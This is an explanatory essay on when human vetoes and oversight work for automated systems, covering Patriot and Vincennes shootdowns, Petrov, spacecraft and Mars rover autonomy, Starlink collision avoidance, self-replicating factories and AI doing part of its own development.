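On 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. According to the RAF board of inquiry's report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), the Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. They sent a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and did so after getting no reply.

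The computer had classified the British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, mainly because of its flight path. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of those that Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The crew had little information that could have corrected this mistake. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change.

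*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the failure of the Tornado's transponder, the device that answers the coded signal, and found that the missile crew had followed the existing rules. The British board agreed that the transponder had failed, probably because it lost power without any warning in the cockpit, but listed the failure as one of several causes. The British account is more convincing, because the armed forces already knew that a missing reply was weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites an Army briefing which stated that earlier exercises in the region had positively identified too few aircraft.

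After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They told batteries to keep their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. Less than two weeks later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the standby setting was all that had kept the system from firing, and the first available launcher fired. When the missile switched on its own sensor to look for its target, it detected a US Navy F-18 and hit it, killing the pilot.

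The commanders had tried to move the system from level 6 to level 5 by adding a human approval. But they used the same switch for preparing to fire and approving fire, and the officer who used it either did not know or did not remember this. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and doubts that the crew knew what they had hit.

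Patriot did well against its intended targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine enemy missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot batteries engaged all nine and destroyed eight, and probably the ninth too. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. The two friendly losses amount to about one for every 20,000 flights, but they made up 18% of the eleven engagements. At the same error rate, the expected number of losses in 400 friendly flights would have been 0.02. So an automatic mode that is acceptable when nearly everything in the sky is hostile can be dangerous when nearly everything is friendly, even if the software works equally well in both cases.

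The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. The Air Force, which has authority over Patriot units in the field, went further and barred the units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask for permission.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

Fear of firing too late had shaped the rules under which the Vincennes sailed. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The crew had not fired a shot in defence. The Navy then made clear to its commanders in the Persian Gulf that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

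On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's radar detected the plane 87 kilometres away. Seven minutes later the captain, Will Rogers, fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board the airliner. The ship's tapes show that the airliner climbed throughout, reached 13,500 feet, stayed inside its air corridor and transmitted a civilian code. Crew members had told Rogers that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, descending and gaining speed as it approached.

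The identification came from a single reading by an operator using a separate device, who picked up a military code associated with F-14s and announced it. He had left the device pointed at the airport area, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main system never attached that code to the airliner. He also checked the airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. Another officer saw the aircraft rising slowly and jumped up to tell Rogers that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

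Rogers did use his power to wait. He had said he would fire at 20 nautical miles, and his chief air-defence adviser urged him to, but he held back because the aircraft was not transmitting a fighter's radar signals. Then an operator began calling out that the aircraft was losing height. The adviser passed this on without looking at the display in front of him, which would have shown it climbing. He later told the inquiry that he had no reason to doubt his colleagues. Rogers was watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not show height.

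Two Navy medical officers attributed the false reports to stress and to what they called scenario fulfilment, in which people who expect an attack misread evidence that does not fit. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives another cause. The Vincennes had first labelled the airliner track 4474, but the computer later switched to another ship's number for it, 4131, and gave 4474 to an American jet far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the American jet.

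Details in the official timeline fit this explanation. Two of the crew remembered the airliner flying at about 445 or 450 knots, but the tapes never show it above 385, while the jet labelled 4474 was flying at 448. The mix-up is a weaker explanation for why an operator kept reporting a descent when his own display should have shown a climb. The error may have started with confusion over the numbers and continued because of what the crew expected.

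The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the error mattered. Crowe thought the height probably had not decided the matter, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from his Aegis system. Crist's and Fogarty's view is more plausible, because Rogers had already delayed once when a piece of evidence was missing. Aegis had recorded the height correctly, but that does not mean it should have made the decision, because it could not tell whether a climbing aircraft was an airliner.

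Another American ship, the frigate USS Sides, was about 18 nautical miles away with an older radar. Its captain saw the aircraft climbing, detected none of an F-14's radar signals, and judged it to be an airliner. He didn't tell the Vincennes because he assumed that Aegis gave its crew better information than he had. Aegis was the better system, but his trust in it led him to withhold the one outside opinion that might have helped.

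Crowe repeated the error after the engagement when he first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. After the inquiry, the defense secretary promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, but nobody was disciplined.

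### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Most of what is known about the Soviet case comes from the recollections of Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, because Moscow has not published an inquiry. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, in a bunker south of Moscow, the satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile. It then reported four more and rated the information as highly reliable. A missile from the United States would have taken roughly half an hour to arrive. After about five minutes, Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

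Petrov reasoned that a country starting a nuclear war would launch hundreds of missiles rather than five, which would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars had detected no missiles, but this was weak evidence so early, because they could not detect a missile until it rose above their horizon. By his own account, he was far from certain. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

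Petrov could not launch anything himself, so popular accounts that credit him alone with preventing a nuclear war overstate his role. If he had confirmed the warning, Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, but they would have had only minutes and would have been relying on the officer whose job was to tell real warnings from false ones. Petrov, like the crew of the Vincennes, had reasons to expect an attack. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and tension with the United States was high. His superiors later reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log.

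### When a veto is worth having

A person's veto is useful only if they have the time, independent information and authority to use it. Petrov had all three. He could wait a few minutes, his argument about the size of an attack did not depend on the satellites, and his superiors expected him to judge the warning. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had formal authority but only a minute to decide, and almost everything they knew came from the system they were supposed to check.

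The Vincennes case shows why the information has to be independent. Four crew members believed that the airliner was descending, which must have sounded like strong confirmation. If four people each have a 10% chance of misreading a display and read it separately, the chance that all four are wrong is 1 in 10,000, but if three of them repeat what the first one said, the chance is still 1 in 10. The inquiry could not establish that the four had reached their conclusion separately. Checking another display would have taken seconds, so more time alone might not have saved the airliner.

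Authority also depends on more than the written rules. A Patriot operator could legally refuse to fire, but he had been trained to trust the computer. American policy requires "positive human control" of such weapons, and Hawley complains that commanders treat this as little more than having someone at the controls. In his view, a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever its mode. The Army has since taught crews to question Patriot's output, but similar mistakes occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise a nearly autonomous system, because they have to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens.

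These cases became famous because something went wrong or nearly did, so they cannot show how often a human veto helps. A veto can also lead to deaths, for instance if a crew hesitated over a real missile like the ones that hit the Stark. Hawley himself accepts automatic fire against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which would overwhelm any crew that tried to approve each shot.

When there are only seconds to act, people have to exercise their judgement earlier. They can narrow the criteria by which a computer classifies a threat, set aside safe corridors for returning aircraft, and decide where and when to allow automatic fire. Baum and Laux would call this anticipatory control. The planners who prepared the Patriot batteries for Iraq had weeks instead of a minute, knew which missiles Iraq possessed, and could have had the criteria changed, so they were in a much better position to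 save the Tornado than the crew who fired at it.

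## Steering satellites and spacecraft

Spacecraft operators also make many of their decisions in advance, usually because they can't control the craft in real time. A satellite in low orbit stays within range of a ground station for only minutes at a time, and a command from Earth takes minutes to reach Mars. Onboard computers therefore do most of the steering, within goals and limits that people set.

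### Pointing a satellite

A satellite's attitude is the direction it faces. Antennas have to point at a ground station and cameras at their subject, so a control loop keeps measuring the attitude and correcting it. Gyroscopes measure how fast the satellite is turning, and other sensors find the Sun or measure the Earth's magnetic field. The computer turns the satellite by changing the speed of small flywheels inside it, called reaction wheels. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other.

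The standard formula resembles the one for cruise control, with an extra term. For small angles around one axis, it is roughly

torque = −k₁ · (angle from the target) − k₂ · (speed of rotation)

The first term turns the satellite towards its target and the second slows the turn. Without the second, the satellite would swing past the target and back again indefinitely, because almost nothing in space would slow it. InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram German research satellite, normally uses a version of this formula. When it is 5° from the target, its settings make it brake if it is turning faster than about 0.7° a second.

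In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) replaced the formula with a neural network that learned to steer by trial and error. It practised on a simulated satellite for hundreds of millions of time steps, scoring more points the closer it came to its target. The researchers varied the simulated satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15% so that the network would not depend on exact values. On 30 October 2025, they let it steer the real satellite, InnoCube. The satellite started about 150° from its target and settled within 1° on every axis in 114 seconds. The researchers describe this as the first successful test of such a controller in orbit.

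In December the researchers ran a retrained network and the usual formula through the same two series of turns. The network settled within 1° on all 13 turns, and the formula on 5. The formula passed every time only when the researchers relaxed the limit to about 2°. They rightly warn against treating this as a direct comparison of performance. Nobody had tried to make the formula precise, because the satellite's most demanding original task needed an accuracy of only 17°. In the first series, the formula took 66 to 74 seconds when it settled, and the network took 44 to 96.

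More impressively, the network coped with faults that were not in its training. Each wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after the operators switched it on, and sometimes failed to respond when turning slowly. These faults delayed the network, which was usually faster in simulation, but it still reached its target.

No person took part in the comparison. A person on the ground could hardly have done so, because a pass lasts about 12 minutes at most and the control loop runs once a second. People choose the target and the limits, and a second program, the Safety Cage, enforces those limits. For example, if the satellite turns faster than 20° a second, the Safety Cage switches the controller off and sends no further commands to the wheels until an operator resets the system. InnoCube can tolerate this because it has solar panels on all its long sides and collects enough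 power even when it tumbles. A spacecraft closing in on a space station cannot safely switch off its controller in this way.

### Docking

To dock, a spacecraft has to reach the station slowly, in the right place and facing the right way. An automatic system typically uses radio signals, lasers or cameras to measure distance, closing speed and alignment, and calculates which thrusters to fire. A pilot who docks by hand uses the same thrusters but may have to judge some of these quantities from a picture.

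Closing speed is hard to judge by eye. Suppose the thrusters can slow the ship by 1 centimetre a second every second. At 100 metres from the station and 1 metre a second, the ship needs 50 metres to stop. At 300 metres and 3 metres a second, it needs 450 metres and will hit the station. Yet in both cases the station grows by 1% a second on the pilot's screen. To tell the two cases apart, the pilot must judge the distance from cues such as how large the station looks. A laser can measure both distance and speed directly. A pilot may still notice something the designers did not expect, such as a sensor that has locked onto the wrong part of the station.

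Neither a person nor a computer can do much if the thrusters fail. In 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on a test flight and lost manoeuvrability as it approached. It regained control before docking, and nobody was hurt, but NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, according to the agency's statement in NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026). A manual override sends commands to the same thrusters, so it protects against this type of failure only if the person can find a way to fly with whatever still works.

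People still decided who would travel in the capsule. NASA studied the flight data, ran tests on the ground, and then brought Starliner home empty in September 2024, after 93 days instead of the planned 8 to 14. The astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March. Starliner's safe landing does not show that NASA was too cautious, because a capsule with a 1 in 50 risk of being lost would still land safely 49 times out of 50.

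SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* reports that NASA later asked an independent team to examine the mishap's technical, organisational and cultural causes. Boeing responded that it had made progress on the technical problems and changed its culture.

### Landing and driving on Mars

Mars is 225 million kilometres from Earth on average, and a radio signal takes 12.5 minutes to cover that distance. A landing craft takes about seven minutes to fall from the top of the atmosphere to the ground. By the time controllers on Earth learn that the descent has begun, the craft has been on the surface for more than five minutes, whether it landed safely or crashed. Even when the planets are closest and a signal takes about three minutes each way, a correction would arrive with less than a minute of the descent left.

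When the Perseverance rover landed in February 2021, an onboard computer compared pictures of the ground with a map made from orbit and steered towards a safe spot. People had chosen the landing area, Jezero Crater, because it once held water. The same computer now helps the rover drive, according to *NASA’s Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which runs the mission.

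The driving software, AutoNav, builds a map of the ground from pairs of camera images and checks each wheel's path for obstacles. It looks up to 15 metres ahead, according to a JPL text that the American broadcaster WDRB republished. Engineers on Earth plan each day's activities and mark areas the rover must stay inside or avoid. Once the rover sets off, they cannot intervene in time, so they are neither in nor on the loop until the drive ends.

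Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, state that Perseverance has done over 90% of its driving autonomously. Their breakdown of the distance up to December 2025 gives a lower figure for the standard autonomous mode:

| Driving mode | How the rover drives | Share of distance | Farthest in one day | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Finds its own way around obstacles | 75% | 403 m | 93 m an hour |
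| Guarded | Follows a path from Earth, but stops at an obstacle | 0.6% | 39 m | 91 m an hour |
| Unguarded | Follows a path from Earth without checking for obstacles | 23% | 93 m | 82 m an hour |

The 90% figure must include some of the unguarded driving, because the other two modes add up to only about 76%. The 75% figure is better for judging who chooses the route. It is still far higher than the figure for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which used a simpler version of AutoNav for about 5% of their distance, according to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*. On 11 October 2026 Perseverance passed Opportunity's distance record of 45.16 kilometres. It took five and a half years, compared with nearly 15 for Opportunity, though it also had the advantage of nuclear rather than solar power.

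AutoNav's main advantage over the planners is that it takes new pictures during the drive. The planners work from images taken beforehand, in which the ground becomes hard to see a short way from the parked rover. This is probably why AutoNav's longest day's drive is more than four times as long as the longest unguarded one. The difference in speed is less informative, because planners may well prescribe the exact path where the ground is difficult, and any driver would be slower there.

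People are more useful when AutoNav's assumptions fail. The rover compares successive images to measure how far it has really moved, since its wheels can slip. This works 99.83% of the time, but in late 2024 the rover crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that the software could not match the images, and two drives stopped early. For the next drive, the planners switched off the rule that had stopped the rover and instead required one successful measurement every 20 metres. The ground was firm, and they knew from the design specifications that the rover could free itself even if its wheels slipped for the full 20 metres. The rover had no means of working out when to relax the original rule.

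The planners have also misjudged terrain. They expected a slope called Summerland Trail to be easy because it was not very steep and looked like ground that rovers had crossed before, but the surface was so loose that many drives ended early. They got the rover up by directing it towards rockier ground, sometimes driving it backwards or across the slope.

In December 2025 engineers tried handing over part of the planning as well. They gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, images from orbit and slope data, and it plotted routes as a series of waypoints, the points where the rover takes up its next instructions. Perseverance drove 210 metres along one route on 8 December and 246 metres along another two days later, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of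 the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

JPL's account describes the routes as made without input from human planners. Anthropic's account, *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, gives people a larger role. Engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving. They then reviewed its plans and made minor changes, including one at a narrow corridor between sand ripples that showed up more clearly in ground-level pictures the model had not seen. This human check was useful because it drew on independent information, which the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado mostly lacked. It also mattered because sand can end a mission, as it did for the Spirit rover, which drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

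The engineers estimate that the model will halve the time needed to plan a route, according to Anthropic. That estimate is based on little experience and was reported by the company that makes the model, and checking the routes also takes time. The two successful drives are also weak evidence of how the model's routes compare with a person's, because nobody drove a human-planned route over the same ground and the rover was looking for obstacles itself during at least the second drive. The engineers took part in the planning, and they could take their time because the rover was parked.

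### Avoiding collisions in orbit

Two satellites in low orbit can meet at more than 10 kilometres a second. Their operators predict where each will be over the next few days, but never exactly, so they calculate a probability of collision and move a satellite if it exceeds a threshold. When the uncertainty is the same in every direction and much larger than the satellites, the probability is roughly

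P = (R² / 2σ²) · e^(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the predicted distance between the satellites at their closest, σ is the uncertainty in that prediction, and R is how close their centres must come for them to touch. Suppose that d is 500 metres and R is 10 metres. Many operators move at a probability of 1 in 10,000. Starlink, SpaceX's fleet of internet satellites, moves at 3 in 10 million, or about 1 in 3.3 million:

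| Uncertainty (σ) | Probability of collision | Usual threshold | Starlink's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | Practically zero | Stay | Stay |
| 200 m | 1 in 18,000 | Stay | Move |
| 350 m | 1 in 6,800 | Move | Move |
| 20 km | 1 in 8 million | Stay | Stay |

The last row shows a weakness of the method. If a satellite's position is uncertain by many kilometres, the calculated probability of a collision is tiny, but this doesn't mean the satellite is safe. SpaceX also uses criteria based on predicted distance, which may catch some of these cases. Understating the uncertainty is dangerous too. If the true uncertainty is 350 metres but the other satellite's operator reports 50, the calculation misses a real risk of 1 in 6,800.

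SpaceX (2026) reported to the US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses its satellites, that its Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, about 1,140 a day or one every 76 seconds. If a person spent half an hour reviewing each one, the company would need about 70 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day, and more to review the warnings that did not lead to a manoeuvre. Case-by-case review can work for an operator with a few satellites and an occasional warning. At Starlink's rate, people cannot give each manoeuvre much thought, but they can realistically control the rule that triggers manoeuvres and review its results.

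Starlink's collision-avoidance manoeuvres rose quickly, from 50,666 in the second half of 2024 to 144,404 in the next six months, according to Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025). But SpaceX lowered its threshold for manoeuvring during that rise, so it is hard to tell how much more dangerous the orbits had become, as de Selding notes in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*. The total for the following half-year was 148,696, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, before it jumped to 207,152.

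The number of manoeuvres is also far higher than the number of collisions prevented. If each of the latest manoeuvres had responded to a risk of exactly 3 in 10 million, together they would have prevented about 0.06 collisions. The real figure is probably higher, because some of the risks must have been well above the threshold. People at SpaceX chose the low threshold that the satellites apply, accepting many unnecessary manoeuvres to avoid a rare collision whose debris could endanger other satellites for years.

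A good rule for one fleet does not settle what two fleets should do when they meet. Suppose two satellites are due to collide and the software on each raises its orbit by the same amount. They may still collide, like two people in a corridor who step to the same side. If each waits for the other, neither moves. Better software on either satellite cannot solve this by itself, because the right manoeuvre depends on what the other satellite does.

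SpaceX often solves the problem by agreeing with another operator on who moves when, so that they don't have to contact each other for every encounter. If the other satellite is passing through Starlink's orbits, its operator is responsible for moving it while the encounter is still a long way off, and SpaceX takes over closer to the time. If the other operator does nothing or too little, the Starlink satellite can still move.

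Such agreements depend on shared data, and SpaceX complains that many operators do not publish their planned paths, while others publish them too late to check or publish paths that are physically impossible for their satellites. Chinese and Russian operators often share neither paths nor contact details. SpaceX has an interest in making its competitors look careless, and in the same filing it asks the regulator to impose reporting duties on them. Still, the problem it describes is serious, because a satellite that changes course without notice makes everyone else's calculations wrong.

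When SpaceX cannot reach the other operator about a high-risk encounter, it moves its own satellite. It reports that, outside its agreements, other operators' satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the six months. Moving whenever nobody answers is safe as long as the other satellite stays on course. If another large fleet did the same, both satellites might move at once, so the operators would have to agree beforehand which satellite should move.

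## Machines that build machines

Machines also build other machines, both in factories and in the companies that develop AI. How much they could build without people depends on closure, the share of the next machine's requirements that existing machines supply. A factory with high closure could produce a second factory with little outside input, and an AI system could produce its successor the same way. Nobody has come close to full closure in either case, and whoever supplies the rest can slow the machines down or stop them.

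### Why circuit boards are easier than cables

Machines have a bigger advantage over people in placing components on circuit boards than in almost any other factory job. Manufacturers rate a single fast placement machine at 40,000 or more components an hour under ideal conditions, or about eleven a second. A person with tweezers places a few hundred an hour, and the smallest components are the size of a grain of sand.

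Much of this speed comes from the way engineers prepare the work, so that the machine only has to repeat a known movement quickly and precisely. Components arrive on reels of tape, all facing the same way and evenly spaced. The board is flat and rigid, and a camera locates it using printed marks. A nozzle picks up each part by suction and sets it down in solder paste. When the solder melts, its surface tension pulls slightly crooked parts straight.

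Most of these advantages disappear when a robot handles a cable. The cable bends as the gripper closes, so the robot can't assume the loose end has stayed in place. Pushing a plug into a socket also depends on forces that a camera can't detect, whereas a person feels the plug catch and wiggles it. Workers therefore still hand-assemble most wiring harnesses, the bundles of cable that run through a car. Cloth, foam and rubber seals cause similar problems.

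Varied products are hard to automate for a different reason. If engineers spend 100 hours preparing a robot for a job, and the robot then saves one minute of work on each unit, they break even after 6,000 units. A phone that sells in the millions easily passes that number. But a factory that makes 200 each of 30 different products would spend 3,000 hours on preparation to save 100 hours of work.

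Tesla found these limits while trying to automate most of the assembly of its Model 3. It had planned to build 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017, but got there only in mid-2018, after it had removed conveyors, given some jobs back to people and put up an extra assembly line in a tent. In April 2018 Elon Musk, the chief executive, admitted that excessive automation had been his mistake. One robot was supposed to lay fluffy fibreglass mats on battery packs, but it often dropped them or put them in the wrong place. A worker would have done the job better, but Tesla gained more when people asked whether the car needed the mats. Engineers tested the car without them, found no noticeable difference in noise, and removed them.

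In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match an adult at draughts or an intelligence test, but difficult or impossible to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He thought this was because evolution has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People see and move without effort, so they fail to notice how complicated these skills are.

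A newer explanation is that programs learn from examples, and the internet holds an enormous amount of text but almost no record of what fingers feel as they plug in a cable. If that is the main obstacle, the gap could close fairly quickly once somebody collects those recordings. Either way, the paradox doesn't apply to all physical work, since the placement machine is far more dexterous than any person as long as every part is in its set position.

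### Robots in factories that make robots

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association, counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, more than half of them in China. It put the total in use worldwide at about 4.66 million. Many of these robots weld or move parts rather than assemble anything.

Some robots build other robots. The Japanese company Fanuc has run a factory near Mount Fuji since 2001 where its robots assemble about 50 new ones a day. Press reports from the factory's early years said it could run unattended for up to 30 days. The Swiss-Swedish company ABB opened a factory in Shanghai in 2022 where robots drive screws, assemble parts and carry materials for new robots.

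This is still a long way from a robot that reproduces itself. A factory can run for a month without anyone in the building, but people design the new models, decide how many to build, and repair the line when it breaks. The factory can also depend on hundreds of suppliers for many of the robots' parts. Nabtesco, for example, a Japanese maker of the precision gears inside robot joints, claims about 60% of the world market for the types used in larger robots.

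Developers of humanoid robots hope that roughly human arms and hands will let the robots do jobs that haven't been set up for machines. Results so far are modest. The American company Figure reports that its robots worked at BMW's plant in South Carolina for about 11 months up to late 2025, and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into a welding station in some 1,250 hours. That is about one part every 50 seconds, at a single job with rigid parts. Fortune, relying on BMW's account, reported in April 2025 that only one robot at a time was doing the job. According to Figure, the forearm broke down more often than any other component.

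In early 2026 the Chinese company UBTech told the Financial Times that its humanoid robots were 30 to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes. The company would gain from quoting a higher number, so this one is more believable than most. Such a robot may still be worth buying, because at 40% of a person's pace it can do the work of an eight-hour shift in 20 hours if it doesn't break down.

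### Self-reproducing machines

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could, even in principle, build a copy of itself. Such a machine seems to need a complete plan of itself. But the plan is part of the machine, so the plan would have to contain a plan of itself, and so on without end.

Von Neumann avoided this by using the plan in two ways. His machine has a constructor that builds whatever a plan specifies, a copier that duplicates a plan without interpreting it, and a controller that runs the other two in turn. It also carries a plan of these three parts, but not of the plan itself. The constructor follows the plan to build a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the plan, and the controller inserts the duplicate into the new machine, which can now do the same. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in the same two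 ways, as instructions for making proteins and as a text to copy.

John von Neumann worked out the details of a self-reproducing machine on a grid of squares, each of which could be in one of 29 states. His colleague Arthur Burks completed and published the work in 1966, after von Neumann's death. It shows that a machine can, in principle, build a copy of itself, but it leaves out the supply of materials. In an earlier version, von Neumann imagined the machine floating among ready-made parts, so it only had to find the right ones and join them.

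A 1980 NASA summer study proposed a 100-tonne "seed" factory on the Moon that would dig up lunar soil, refine it, make parts and assemble a copy of itself in about a year. Computer chips and some precision parts would still have to come from Earth. NASA never built the factory, but the design's dependence on deliveries matters a great deal for human control.

Suppose a factory weighs M tonnes and its closure is c, measured by weight. To grow from one factory to N, somebody outside has to supply

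(N − 1) · M · (1 − c)

tonnes. At 95% closure, each copy of a 100-tonne factory needs 5 tonnes from outside. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024, so the outside world has to supply 1,023 × 5 = 5,115 tonnes. The factories make the other 97,185 tonnes of the new machinery themselves.

The 5% looks small, but the amount doubles every year along with the factories. The table compares unlimited deliveries with a supplier who sends no more than 100 tonnes a year, enough for 20 copies:

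| Year | Factories, unlimited supply | Deliveries needed that year | Factories, at most 100 tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 tonnes | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 80 tonnes | 32 |
| 6 | 64 | 160 tonnes | 52 |
| 8 | 256 | 640 tonnes | 92 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,560 tonnes | 132 |

The limit makes no difference for the first five years. After that, the factories can add only 20 copies a year, so they take about 55 years instead of ten to reach 1,024. If the supplier stops deliveries, growth stops, although the existing factories keep running until a part they can't replace breaks. Raising closure to 99% would cut the total to 1,023 tonnes, but the supplier could still halt growth unless closure were complete.

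Weight can also be a misleading measure of closure, because the parts that are hardest to make may weigh almost nothing. In March 2022 several German car plants stopped production when the war in Ukraine cut off their supply of hand-assembled wiring harnesses. A harness is a small part of a car's weight and price, but the plants could not finish cars without it. The supplier of such a part has leverage only until the buyer can find or build a replacement.

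### How much of AI development machines do

AI developers face a version of the same question, because their models now do part of the work of making better models. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. As of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared software, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

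The figure counts lines of code in production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company considers it conservative, because its tracking has gaps and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. But lines are a crude measure of work. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

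Besides code, a new model takes chips, electricity, data, experiments and decisions about what to try, so 80% of the code does not mean 80% closure. If writing code took 30% of a project's time and Claude made it instant, the project would still take 70% as long, so it would go only about 1.4 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic reports running into it.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, under which Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the measure uses a scale by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. "Leads" means AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from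 a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5. So even where Claude leads, a person still has supervisory control, choosing the task and watching over it.

Anthropic reports both figures about itself. It drew the 26% from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to rate AI's work carries its own risk. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as rating error, but outsiders can't check whether the true figure is nearer 15% or 35%.

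### Tasks with a score and tasks without one

Claude does best when people have already set the goal and a program can score each attempt. Anthropic asks every new model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The result depends heavily on how slow the original code was, so it doesn't mean that real training runs became 52 times faster.

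Anthropic also had agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, work on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

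Most research questions don't come with a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two such questions, taken from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of access to the model, and extra money for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' results as they would any submission.

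They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering without human help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own, but they gave up on good ideas too early. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours, after small tests failed, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

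Criticism did not help the agents much. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the authors later named. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than rethinking the research. Viet Nguyen, who graded one of the papers, objected that the agent had tried a few signals, seen them fail, and concluded that no useful signal existed.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around it, failed in much the same way, which makes bad luck or a faulty set-up a less likely explanation. Both models have since had successors. Nine of the eleven research team members who gave predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors,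 but the agents did not, which is a reason to avoid reading too much into the failure.

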